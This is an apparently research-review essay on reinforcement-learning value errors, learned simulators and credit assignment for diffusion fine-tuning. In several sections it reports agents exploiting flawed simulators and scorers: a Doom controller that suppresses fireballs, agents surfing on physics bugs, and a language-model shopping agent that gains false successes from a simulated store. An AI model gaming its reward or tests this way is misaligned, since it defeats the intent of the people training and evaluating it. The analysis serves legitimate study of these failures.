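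The experiment covered 336 configurations on 57 games, with three runs each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in absolute value. Estimates passed that limit, which van Hasselt and colleagues called *soft divergence*, in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning. They frequently passed a million but typically came back down, and none became infinite. With a second trainable weight, the estimates in the two-state example also explode and then return to 0.

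Plain Q-learning soft-diverged in 94% of runs when it bootstrapped after one step, but in 21% when it relied less on bootstrapping by first collecting ten steps of actual rewards. Replaying transitions with large TD errors more often, which makes the data more off-policy, raised the rate from 52% to 77%. Larger networks diverged more often than small ones (67% against 53%). Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected the opposite because a flexible network can treat states more separately.

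Soft divergence was generally associated with poor play. Some runs still played reasonably well with value estimates around 1,000, probably because choosing an action requires only ranking the actions correctly. A method that uses the size of the estimates, such as one that calculates reward gains, would not have that protection.

### Target networks

A *target network* is a copy of the critic that supplies V(s′) in the target and stays fixed between occasional refreshes. It prevents each update to the critic from immediately changing the critic's own target.

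In the two-state example, suppose training refreshes the copy every 100 updates and uses only the transition from A. Between refreshes, the target stays at 1.8 times the copied w, and w converges to it. The error therefore grows 1.8-fold per 100 updates instead of 2,200-fold. After 1,000 updates it is about 357 times its original size, so the target network slows the divergence but doesn't prevent it.

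The slowdown helped considerably on Atari, where the variants that took their target values from a separate network were the most stable. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proved convergence for several linear algorithms that otherwise diverge. Besides the separate network, the proof requires projections in the target-network update and a ridge penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero and so changes the solution that training reaches. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks.

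### Choosing the highest estimate

Q-learning has another source of error, the maximum in its target. Suppose ten actions all have true value 0, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation 1. Every estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten is about 1.54 on average. This *maximisation bias* arises because picking the largest estimate tends to select actions with positive errors.

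The highest of several value estimates can be too high even when their errors aren't random. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that if m actions are equally good and their errors average zero with mean square C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, that is a third. They also fitted polynomials to noise-free values at different sets of points, and the highest curve was above the true value almost everywhere.

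Bootstrapping passes the bias on to earlier states. If every state has ten such actions and fresh errors arise at each step back, each step turns a bias of b into γ(b + 1.54). At γ = 0.9 the bias levels off near 13.9, while at γ = 1 it grows by 1.54 per step. Each step multiplies the existing bias by γ, which is at most 1, so this accumulation is not self-reinforcing in the strict sense. Shared weights can make it self-reinforcing, as in the two-state example.

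A *double estimator* removes the bias in the ten-action case by using one set of estimates to select the action and a second, independent set to estimate its value. The errors in the second set don't affect which action is selected, so the selected action's second estimate has an average error of 0.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver adapted this to deep networks as Double DQN, in which the current network selects the action and the target network evaluates it. On the six Atari games they plotted, the original network's estimates ended well above the returns its policy achieved, while Double DQN's were much closer. In two games with extreme overestimation, scores fell when the overestimation began. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that the correction is only partial. The target network is an older copy of the same network, so the two probably share many errors.

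The 2018 Atari study separated this effect from that of target networks. One variant used an old copy of the network to select the action and the current network to evaluate it, which reduces overestimation without holding the target values fixed. Soft divergence occurred in 33% of its runs, compared with 61% for plain Q-learning. If a method generated several previews and kept the highest-scoring one, the same selection effect would inflate the winning score.

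### Values that no available policy can achieve

*Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) describes *delusional bias*, an error that remains even without noise. It occurs when a target assumes a combination of actions that no policy the model can represent would take.

The example has four states in a row, with the actions "continue" and "stop". Continuing from state 4 earns 2. Stopping at state 1 earns 0.3 and leads to state 4 with probability 0.1; otherwise the episode ends. All other rewards are 0. Continuing throughout would earn 2, but the critic cannot represent that policy. It scores "continue" as 0.8θ at state 2 and −θ at state 3, and "stop" as 0 at both, so for any weight θ, "continue" scores higher than "stop" in at most one of the two states.

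The best policy the critic can express stops at state 1 and continues if it reaches state 4, earning 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average. Q-learning misses this policy because its updates pull θ in opposite directions. A high value for continuing from state 3 requires a negative θ, but that value then becomes the target for continuing from state 2, which pushes θ upwards. Training settles at θ ≈ −0.235. At state 4 this gives "continue" a score of 0.235, below the 0.279 for "stop", so the learned policy stops there too and earns 0.3.

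A double estimator cannot fix this, because the error comes from the combination of choices. Lu and colleagues instead store each value with the weight settings that would justify it, and discard combinations of choices that no setting allows. They proved that this finds the best policy the model can express, given a way to check which combinations are possible. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version for deep networks that needs less computation and penalizes inconsistent targets.

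The soft value depends on a related assumption, that the network can represent any policy. It is the value of the best possible policy, so it may be higher than any fine-tuned network could achieve.

### TD critics in language-model training

Critics for language models mostly avoid taking a maximum over value estimates. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), existing actor-critic methods for these models use the critic only to reduce variance, and none trains the policy directly through it. The critics' targets are based on the tokens the policy actually wrote, so maximisation bias and the kind of delusional bias that comes from taking a maximum are minor concerns, but errors from bootstrapping remain.

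Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tested the effect of bootstrapping on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve sometimes, so a sound method should reach nearly full reward. With λ = 1, training was stable once they replaced PPO's limit on policy changes with one based on absolute changes in token probability. Lowering λ to 0.99 made it unstable again. PPO had collapsed even at λ = 1, so bootstrapping is not the only cause of instability.

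One problem was that the critic predicted values outside the range 0 to 1, although every reward was either 0 or 1. Qi and colleagues passed the critic's output through a function that keeps it in that range, which made training stable at λ = 0.99. This prevents the estimates from growing without bound, but they can still be badly wrong within the range.

They then changed only the critic's target, from a bootstrapped one to the final reward, and left λ at 0.99 for the policy update. Rewards rose faster and more steadily. With the bootstrapped target, the share of the target's variance that the critic explained, a standard measure of fit, had quickly approached 1 even though policy training was unstable. The target was easy to predict because it contained the critic's own previous estimates. A good fit to a bootstrapped target is therefore weak evidence that the critic is accurate, and comparing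 its estimates with final rewards is more informative.

Bootstrapping also matters more in long responses. At λ = 0.99, the final reward's weight in a token's advantage estimate is about 37% if the token comes 100 tokens before the end, but about 0.004% if it comes 1,000 tokens before. The estimate for an early token in a long response therefore consists almost entirely of differences between the critic's predictions. Qi and colleagues got the best balance with λ = 1 − 1/(0.4n) for a response of n tokens, which keeps the final reward's weight at the first token near 8% for any long response.

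*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes a related test with a language model that acts over many turns. When a system crash cut a run short, valuing the missing remainder at 0 led to faster learning and higher final success than using the critic's estimate, the choice recommended in theory. Using 0 underestimates unfinished runs, but the error is predictable and does not depend on the critic. *Le Critique* avoids bootstrapping by using λ = 1 for both the critic's target and the advantage, so a poor critic makes the policy gradient noisier but does not bias it.

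These results favour targets based on final rewards. They do not show that an error grew by a fixed factor, the way it does in the two-state example, because none of the experiments measured error growth and the policy was changing at the same time.

### Is a scored preview bootstrapping?

Diffusion and flow models can bootstrap. *Value Gradient Sampler* (2025) trains a critic on noisy states to match its own estimate one denoising step later, using a target network for stability. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) trains a generative model of future states partly on the model's own earlier predictions. *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) examines critics that are flow models and generate possible returns from noise. Bootstrapping these critics is harder because the target equation fixes only the distribution of finished returns, not the path from noise to return.

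Scoring a preview with an outside reward resembles these methods. With no intermediate reward and γ = 1, the TD error is V(s′) − V(s), which has the same form as a reward gain. But TD learning uses this difference to correct V, whereas Savani and colleagues use it to update the policy. Their method never trains one preview's score to match another's. The score comes from a reward model with fixed weights, so the target contains no learned value estimate and the method does not bootstrap. That would change if the scorer were a critic trained by TD learning, because its scores would contain any errors left by bootstrapping.

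The preview can be inaccurate even without bootstrapping. *PIRF* (2025) compared preview rewards with final rewards for 800 samples from a diffusion model of fluid flow through a porous material. The error remained high even late in the 20 sampling steps, perhaps because a reward for obeying a physical equation is sensitive to small flaws. But the scoring itself does not make the error grow, because with a fixed outside reward, any feedback loop must involve the policy.

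## How planning inside a learned model rewards its mistakes

A predictor with fixed weights can still become less accurate during training, because the policy can move to states where the predictor makes larger errors. Researchers have studied this problem most in model-based reinforcement learning, which trains a policy partly or wholly inside a learned simulator, a network that predicts the next state, and often the reward, after each action. *Model exploitation* occurs when optimisation leads the policy to states where the simulator's errors raise the policy's estimated value. It is one kind of *exploitable shortcut*, a change to the policy that raises the estimated value without raising the final reward.

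A simulator makes prediction errors whether or not it is used for planning, but choosing the plan with the highest simulated value favours overestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true value of 0.5, and a simulator values 980 of them correctly, 10 at 1 and 10 at 0. Its average error is zero, and it values a randomly picked plan correctly 98% of the time. But the plan with the highest simulated value is always one of the 10 it overrates. This resembles the maximisation bias of Q-learning, except that running the simulator again does not help, because it makes the same mistake every time.

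Testing the simulator on held-out data gives little protection. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* that this test measures accuracy on states like those in the training data, while optimisation steers the policy towards states where data are scarce.

### Winning a game that exists only in the model

The best-known example is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a level of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. From 10,000 games played at random, one network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict a probability distribution over the next compressed frame, and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside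 the game simulated by these networks.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting at all during some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller's movements made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber thought such tricks were easier to find because the controller also received the simulator's internal state as an input.

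To counter this, they raised the sampling temperature. This makes the predicted frames more random, so a trick works less reliably. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Mean score in the learned game | Mean score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

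A random policy scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned game had learned nothing useful. In the first row, where the temperature was 0.1, the simulated monsters never shot, no matter what the controller did. Almost any policy would have scored well there, so that row is not clear evidence of exploitation. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence, because they depended on how the controller moved.

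Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by testing controllers in the real game. They could not have found it from scores in the learned game, which were highest at 0.10. Scores also varied widely from game to game, with a standard deviation of about 550 at a temperature of 1.15.

Hand-written simulators have exploitable errors too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Doom case and another in which agents playing hide-and-seek learned to "surf" on boxes by exploiting a flaw in a physics engine. In an earlier version of that game, hiders picked up a wall and kept running away with it until the researchers enclosed the playing area. A learned simulator is harder to repair this way because it can be wrong wherever its training data are sparse.

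### Several models instead of one

Kurutach and colleagues studied six simulated robots. They repeatedly collected real data (here, from the physics engine), fitted a neural network to it and trained the policy on that network's predictions. When they used a single network for a swimming robot, the predicted return rose during each round of policy training while the real return fell.

They replaced the single network with an *ensemble*, several networks trained on the same data but with different starting weights and in a different order. A randomly chosen network predicted each simulated step, so exploiting an error raised the simulated reward only if many networks shared that error. They stopped training the policy when fewer than 70% of the networks predicted further improvement. Performance rose as the ensemble grew from one network to 5, 10 and 20, most noticeably on the harder tasks.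 The full method performed as well as methods that use no simulator, while using about a hundredth as much real data.

Using the mean or median of the networks' predictions did not work as well. The policy still overfitted on one of the robots, because a single combined prediction does not show how much the networks' predictions differ. An ensemble also cannot reveal an error that all its networks share, and networks with the same design and the same data probably share some.

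### Short rollouts from real states

Rollout length matters because errors accumulate. If each simulated step has an independent 1% chance of an error, about 95% of 5-step rollouts contain no error (0.99⁵), compared with about 60% of 50-step rollouts and under 1% of 500-step rollouts. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because once a simulator has predicted a wrong state, it must continue from that state, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

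Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, derived a limit on how far a policy's real return can fall below its simulated return. For full-length rollouts, the limit is

2γ · r_max · (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4 · r_max · ε_π/(1 − γ).

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, ε_m is the simulator's error per step, and ε_π measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount is 0.99, the simulator's error is 1% and the policy has not moved, the formula allows a gap of 198. No return can exceed 100, so the formula guarantees nothing in this case.

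Janner and colleagues therefore started each rollout from a state that the policy had reached in the real environment and simulated only k steps from there. The part of the limit that comes from simulator error then becomes 2 · r_max · k · ε_m/(1 − γ), which is 10 for 5-step rollouts in the same example. But when they made worst-case assumptions about the simulator's accuracy under a new policy, the best choice was k = 0, or not using the simulator at all. Short rollouts looked worthwhile only after the researchers measured how quickly the error actually grew as the policy changed. It grew more slowly when the simulator had more training data.

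On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the learned model's rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, though single-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. The model was still fairly accurate over 200 steps, but policies trained on rollouts of that length did worse. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. On a four-legged robot, the method did as well after 300,000 environment steps as a method without a learned model did after 3 million.

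The Hopper policy's simulated returns closely matched its real returns. Across tasks, simulated returns tended to be too low, whereas exploitation would have made them too high. Because the method also used an ensemble, this check does not show that short rollouts alone would have been enough.

All this work dates from 2018 and 2019 and used networks that are tiny by current standards, so its numbers are weak evidence of how accurate a simulator can be now. But the argument about selection applies to a network of any size.

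### Learning from states that cannot occur

Even with short rollouts, many methods use a critic to estimate the value of the last state (bootstrapping). If that state cannot occur in reality, real experience will never correct the estimate. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) call such estimates hallucinated values in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*. Their *hallucinated value hypothesis* is that training the values of real states towards the values of simulated states makes it harder to learn a good policy.

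They tested it first in BorderWorld, a 42 × 42 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and a border of cells that the agent can never enter. The simulator was perfect except that it predicted the agent could move into the border, and every value started at 1. Experience corrected the values of cells the agent could visit, but the border cells kept values that were too high. Simulated moves passed these values on to the reachable cells beside the border, so the agent kept walking towards the border instead of the goal.

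Running the simulator backwards can avoid this. A forward simulator predicts what follows a real state, so planning updates the real state's value towards that of a simulated state. A backward simulator predicts what might have come before a real state, so planning can update the simulated state's value towards that of the real one. If the backward chain is longer than one step, every update must still take its target from the real state at the end of the chain. Over 250,000 steps, averaged across 30 runs, methods that updated real states towards simulated ones stopped making progress, while methods that avoided such updates kept reaching the goal.

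The researchers designed BorderWorld to produce the failure, so they also tested the methods on three standard tasks, using a simulator learned from 100,000 samples of each. The backward method with multi-step targets did best overall. In Catcher and Puddleworld, every method that updated the values of real states towards those of simulated states did worse than Q-learning with no simulator.

In the third task, Cartpole, however, two of those same methods beat Q-learning. In Puddleworld, a backward method limited to one simulated step did worse than Q-learning even though it avoided hallucinated values. Multi-step targets also pass reward information back to earlier states faster, which may explain part of the winning method's lead. Updating the simulator during training did not remove the overall pattern. A hallucinated value that is too low can be especially persistent because the agent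 avoids the state and never collects the data that would correct the simulator.

The hypothesis matters for previews only if a critic scores them, as in the robot-control method of Ding and colleagues. A preview halfway between two possible actions may be an action the policy never takes, and the critic's value for it may be as arbitrary as the value of a border cell.

### Averaging removes noise but not bias

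Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Training in Imagination* that whether averaging over more rollouts avoids these problems depends on the kind of error. They analysed REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes each action more or less likely according to the rewards that follow it.

Suppose each observed reward equals the true reward plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². The estimated gradient is still correct on average, because the noise has no connection with the actions. The noise increases the estimate's variance by at most

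σ² · H · W²/(K(1 − γ)²),

where H is the number of steps in a rollout, K is the number of rollouts and W² is an average limit on the squared gradient of an action's log-probability. The extra variance shrinks towards zero as K grows.

Now suppose the observed reward contains a fixed error b(s, a) that depends on the state and the action. Let B be the discounted total of these errors that the policy collects on average. The expected return under the observed rewards is the true expected return plus B, so the average gradient is g + ∇B, where g is the true gradient. Averaging K independent estimates divides their variance by K but leaves this average unchanged. The mean squared error is therefore

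Var/K + ‖∇B‖²,

where Var is the variance of a single-rollout estimate. The second term does not contain K, so more rollouts cannot reduce it.

B affects training only through its gradient. If a scorer adds 0.2 to every finished output, B is 0.2 for every policy, so its gradient is zero and training is unaffected. But if the scorer adds 0.2 only to outputs containing a certain phrase, and the policy writes that phrase with probability p, then B = 0.2p, and training will push p upwards no matter how many rollouts it averages. A reward model has this kind of error if it makes the same mistake each time it scores the same output.

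The bias result assumes that the rollouts follow the true dynamics, the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. For learned dynamics, Timor and colleagues give a separate upper bound on the error in the return, which is the sum of a reward-error term and a dynamics-error term. It requires deterministic, sufficiently smooth dynamics. The bound held in all 525 numerical tests, but in the median test it was about 65 times the actual error, which is too loose to predict the size of an error. It does show that exact dynamics remove the dynamics error but leave the reward error.

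### When the rollout is the real process

Diffusion sampling and text generation have exact dynamics, because each action determines the next state. If a method runs the sampler from x_t to the end with the same weights, step schedule and added noise that the model uses in normal generation, the result is a true sample of what x_t can become. The same holds for text that the model completes itself. Errors can still come from the scorer and from having too few samples, but an update cannot raise the average score of such rollouts without raising the average score of the model's real outputs. The scorer can still be exploited, though an answer key leaves less room for this than a learned reward model.

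A preview skips steps, so it predicts the result of the full rollout instead of computing it. A policy could then learn to produce noisy images whose previews score well but whose full completions do not. This follows from the argument about learned simulators, but the experiments with robots and games do not show that it happens in image models.

The analogy is also imperfect. Like the short rollouts of Janner and colleagues, a preview starts from a state that was actually reached. It is also a single prediction rather than a long chain, so the arithmetic of 1% error per step does not apply. Its error depends mainly on how much of the image is still undecided, so denoising partway first reduces the error, much as a smaller k does for a simulated robot.

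For language models, the dynamics stop being exact when the text includes replies from outside the model, such as website search results, tool outputs or a user's messages. A language model that predicts those replies is acting as a learned simulator.

### Language models as simulators

Imagined replies are attractive because real tools and websites can be slow, and some actions, such as purchases, are hard to undo. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) uses a language model to generate tool replies, so that reinforcement learning can run without the real tools. According to *EnvSimBench* (2026), this is difficult because real software follows exact rules, while a language model generates whatever text seems likely.

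A simulator can be badly wrong and still seem consistent. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) tested an agent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. The agent succeeded in 93% of real tasks and in 97% of tasks simulated by a prompted language model. When the researchers replayed the actions from the simulated tasks in the real environment, only 3% succeeded. The prompted model could generate a false result for an action and keep later results consistent with it, so the agent reached its goal in a household that didn't match the real one. With a simulator that reconstructed the environment's rules, the agent succeeded in fewer simulated tasks (88%), but 85% of the action sequences worked in the real environment.

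Replaying fixed actions is a harsh test, because the agent cannot adapt when the real reply differs from the imagined one. The 3% therefore measures how faithful the simulator was, and the agent's ability is closer to 93%. The test also doesn't show that the agent sought out the simulator's errors.

Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, provide better evidence of exploitation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to shop on WebShop, a simulated store where a purchase must satisfy every requirement in the request. One version trained in WebShop itself. Another trained in a language model that predicted WebShop's pages and judged whether each attempt had succeeded. After 120 updates, the first version succeeded on 65.0% of test tasks in WebShop and the second on 51.5%. By 150 updates, the gap had narrowed to 63.5% against 56.5%.

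They also replayed simulated shopping trips from several points in training and compared the simulated outcomes with the store's. Among 1,024 trips, false successes rose from 37 at update 30 to 118 at update 60 and 131 at update 75. False failures stayed between 8 and 12. The simulator's weights were frozen and the tasks were the same each time, so the increase came from changes in the agent.

Between updates 30 and 60, false successes grew about 3.2-fold, while the agent's success rate in the actual store grew about 1.6-fold. We would expect some increase in false successes from an agent that completes more purchases, because the simulator has more chances to count a bad purchase as a success. The faster growth in false successes suggests that training favoured purchases that only the simulator would count as successes, although the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different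 tasks.

The agent's training compared eight attempts at the same task, so a wrong verdict from the simulator mattered only if it changed how the attempts compared. If the simulator wrongly approved all eight, the error cancelled out, as a constant bias does in the analysis by Timor and colleagues. But errors rarely cancelled out. In 422 of the 434 groups with at least one wrong verdict, the agent received a different training signal than correct verdicts would have given.

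Mao and colleagues then corrected some of the verdicts during training, in runs that also gave the simulator the real history of earlier pages. The success rate was 60.5% when they corrected false successes in half of the groups, 52.5% when they corrected false failures, and 45.0% when they corrected neither. Correcting both gave 55.0%, oddly less than correcting false successes alone, which suggests that differences of about five points may be noise, since each figure comes from one training run and 200 test tasks.

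A simulator's errors can also work against the agent. In simulated ALFWorld tasks, Mao and colleagues found 97 false failures and 45 false successes. Agents can also learn useful skills from an imperfect simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports gains on two agent benchmarks after training in about 4,000 environments simulated by a language model. It also reports that training in deliberately difficult simulated situations produced better agents than training in real environments alone.

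Results for robots are similar. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), policies trained in learned simulators always improved on the starting policy but did worse than policies trained in the original physics simulator. On a bottle-adjusting task, success rates were 63% to 71% after training in three learned simulators and at least 79% after training in the original. These are the best scores from any point in training, so they would not show a later decline caused by exploitation. Success rates also may not reveal a simulator's errors about how a policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found such errors in all seven learned simulators it tested.

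Combining simulated and real experience worked best in WebShop. After 30 updates in the actual store, Mao and colleagues sent a random half of the groups to the simulator and reached 68.5% success at update 150, compared with 63.5% from the store alone, while training on 40% fewer groups there. They also tried training only in the simulator and replaying a quarter of the groups in the store to correct their rewards. Starting from an agent with 75 updates in the simulator, choosing that quarter at random led to 53.5% success by update 120. Choosing the groups whose training signal seemed likely to change most raised this to 61.0%. When they trained from scratch with three random seeds, the average advantage over random choice was smaller, at 2.5 points.

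## Whether the prediction serves as baseline, reward gain, target or objective

The effect of an inaccurate prediction on the policy depends on how the update uses it, and some updates cancel its errors. Suppose a model previews the finished image from a noisy one, and the preview scores 0.9, although every image the noisy one could become would score about 0.5. If the update subtracts the 0.9 from the final reward, the error averages out. But if the update credits the 0.9 to the step that produced the noisy image, the policy learns to produce more noisy images like that one.

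### A wrong baseline does not bias the update

Policy-gradient methods multiply the credit for each action by ∇log π(a | s), the direction in which a change to the weights makes the action more likely, and average the results. Most also subtract a *baseline* b(s) from the credit, usually an estimate of the state's value before the action. In state s, the baseline's average contribution to the update is

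Σ_a π(a | s) · b(s) · ∇log π(a | s) = b(s) · Σ_a ∇π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0.

The first equality holds because π · ∇log π = ∇π, and the second because the probabilities always sum to 1. For a denoising step, an integral over the possible next images replaces the sum. The proof does not require b(s) to be accurate. It requires only that b(s) be the same whichever action the policy takes in that state, and that the update not send gradients through b(s).

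A bad baseline adds variance to the gradient estimate. Take two equally likely actions with rewards 1 and 0, and a policy with a single weight, the log-odds of the better action. The true gradient is 0.25, and with a baseline of 0.5, every sample gives exactly that estimate. If the baseline is 10, each sample gives either −4.5 or 5. The average is still 0.25, but it takes about 9,000 samples to bring the standard error down to 0.05.

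A method can therefore subtract the preview's score at x_t from the final reward without biasing the update, however large the Jensen gap is. Subtracting the preview's score after the step can bias the update, because that score depends on which step the policy took.

### Two runs and five ways to credit them

Suppose two runs start from the same noise and take two steps each. In run A, the preview scores 0.2 at the start and 0.9 after the first step, and the finished image scores 0.5. In run B, the scores are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The finished image's score is the actual reward, so run B ends with the higher reward.

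| Credit given to a step | A, step 1 | A, step 2 | B, step 1 | B, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sum of all scores after the step | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Score of the state it reaches | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Its own gain | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Its own gain plus all later gains | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Summing the scores favours A's first step, by 1.4 to 1.0, because it counts the high preview as a reward. Summing the gains favours B's first step, by 0.4 to 0.3. In this sum, the 0.9 is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last scores remain.

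Crediting each step with only its own gain (*greedy* crediting) gives A's first step 0.7 and B's 0.2. A's gains add up to only 0.3, but the update never uses that total. It applies the −0.4 to the probability of the second step, which does not discourage the first. If every possible second step leads to an image scoring about 0.5, they all receive about −0.4, and these penalties cancel out on average, as a baseline does.

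The score before a step is a baseline, so greedy crediting gives the same average update as crediting each step with the score of the state it reaches. A's first step gets 0.5 more credit than B's under both rules. Subtracting the earlier score reduces variance but does not correct the error in the later score.

Whether greedy crediting is wrong here depends on whether the 0.9 is accurate. If the expected reward after A's first step really was 0.9, and an unlucky second step spoiled the image, 0.7 is the correct credit because it is the first step's true advantage. Adding the later gains would still be correct on average, but the credit would also vary with the luck of every later step. Greedy crediting reduces this variance but introduces bias from the previews.

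### Gains as potential-based shaping

*Reward shaping* adds rewards along the way to speed up learning, but it can also change what the agent learns to do. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that receives a reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Ng, Harada and Russell identified a safe form of reward shaping in 1999. They assigned each state s a *potential* Φ(s) and added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If potential is higher near a ball, an agent gains potential by approaching the ball and loses it by moving away, so going back and forth earns nothing. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) restate the theorem that, for any bounded potential, this shaping leaves the best policy unchanged and lowers every state's optimal value by Φ(s).

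The proof uses the same cancellation as in the two runs. Over a whole run, every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so the discounted total changes by −Φ(s_0). This change is the same for every policy starting from s_0, so the ranking of policies cannot change. The argument still holds with a KL penalty, because the penalty doesn't alter the size of the shift.

Reward gains fit this form exactly when γ = 1, the potential of a noisy image is its preview's score, and finished images have a potential of 0. At each step before the last, the gain is the change in preview score. At the last step, it is the final reward minus the last preview's score. A policy that maximises the expected total gain also maximises the expected final reward, however inaccurate the previews are.

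The guarantee has conditions:

- The potential may depend on the state, but two routes to the same state must give it the same potential.
- Finished outputs must all have the same potential, normally 0. Otherwise, errors in their potentials would favour some outputs over others.
- The learner must use the same discount as the shaping term. Greedy crediting violates this condition, because it ignores all later rewards (a discount of 0), whereas the gains use a discount of 1.
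- The learner must choose actions by their relative values. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, point out that the proofs need this because shaping changes the absolute values.

Previews change whenever training updates the network that produces them, so their scores are a potential that changes over time. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the guarantee still holds, even if the potential never converges, as long as the method fixes each state's potential when the agent arrives there and subtracts the same number when it leaves. Suppose instead that run A reached its middle state with a score of 0.9, but an update lowered that score to 0.7 before the method calculated the second gain. The gains would be 0.7 and −0.2, for a total of 0.5 instead of 0.3. Calculating all of a run's scores with one set of weights avoids this error.

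With a fixed potential Φ, shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as starting its value table at Φ. Devlin and Kudenko showed that this equivalence fails when the potential changes during training, so an agent may explore differently, although a single agent's best policy stays the same.

### When the prediction is a target or the objective

A critic trained to match preview scores learns their errors. In run A, it would learn to value the middle state at 0.9. This does no lasting harm if the method uses the critic only as a baseline, but it does if the critic scores the state that a step reaches. Training the critic on final rewards would correct the error, because its target would be 0.5.

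Adamczyk and colleagues studied a case in which the shaping potential is itself a learned value estimate. They set Φ to η times the agent's current estimate V, so the training target becomes

r + γ(1 + η)V(s′) − ηV(s).

The estimate now appears in its own target twice. The tabular version provably converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99, the upper limit is only 0.005, and it shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, the usual setting for image and text generation. Yet on 40 Atari games, an η of about 2 worked best. The condition is sufficient for convergence, so training at 2 may still converge, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Errors in the potential don't change the best policy, however large they are, but a critic trained on its own potential may still fail to converge.

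When the prediction itself is the objective, even the cancellation is lost. *Perceptual Values from Observation* (2019), which trains agents using values learned from observation, warns that an agent maximising a flawed value function may get stuck in states whose value is overestimated. It therefore also tests the learned values as a shaping potential. For images, maximising the sum of preview scores would likewise favour run A.

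### Stepwise-Flow-GRPO

Savani and colleagues call their method Stepwise-Flow-GRPO. They decline to optimise preview scores directly because this would produce high-scoring previews instead of high-scoring finished images. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Choose a prompt and one sample of pure noise, and generate a group of images from them. The images differ only because the sampler adds fresh noise at each of its ten steps.
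2. Complete every noisy state in five deterministic steps and score the result.
3. Subtract successive scores to get the gain for each step.
4. Subtract the average gain over all runs and steps in the group, and divide by the standard deviation.
5. Make each step more or less likely according to this credit, with a limit on how far the policy can move in one update and the usual KL penalty.

Early gains tend to be larger, and pooling all the steps in the fourth stage preserves their greater influence. Normalising each step separately led to similar final rewards but slower learning.

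Savani and colleagues note that the gains sum to the last score minus the first, so maximising them is equivalent to maximising the final improvement. This is true of the total, but the algorithm credits each step with only its own gain. In the two runs above, it gives A's first step a normalised credit of 1.35 and B's 0.06, whereas Flow-GRPO would give −1 to both of A's steps and 1 to both of B's. Apart from the effects of normalisation and the limit on policy changes, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO still favours steps that lead to high-scoring predictions.

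Even so, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO learned faster than Flow-GRPO in all four main comparisons and ended with a higher reward in three. It needed a third to half as many updates to reach a given reward. Each update took longer, but training converged 20% to 40% sooner. These rewards come from finished images, so the improvement was not limited to the predictions.

Stepwise-Flow-GRPO's advantage over Flow-GRPO was smaller on a measure that training did not target. After training on PickScore, both methods scored 0.60 on GenEval without classifier-free guidance. With guidance, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO scored 0.71 and Flow-GRPO scored 0.68. When trained on GenEval for 400 GPU-hours, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO reached 0.87, compared with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO. But the 0.72 comes from the Flow-GRPO paper, and other published results for Flow-GRPO are as high as 0.95, so the gap is weak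 evidence of how the two methods would compare after longer training.

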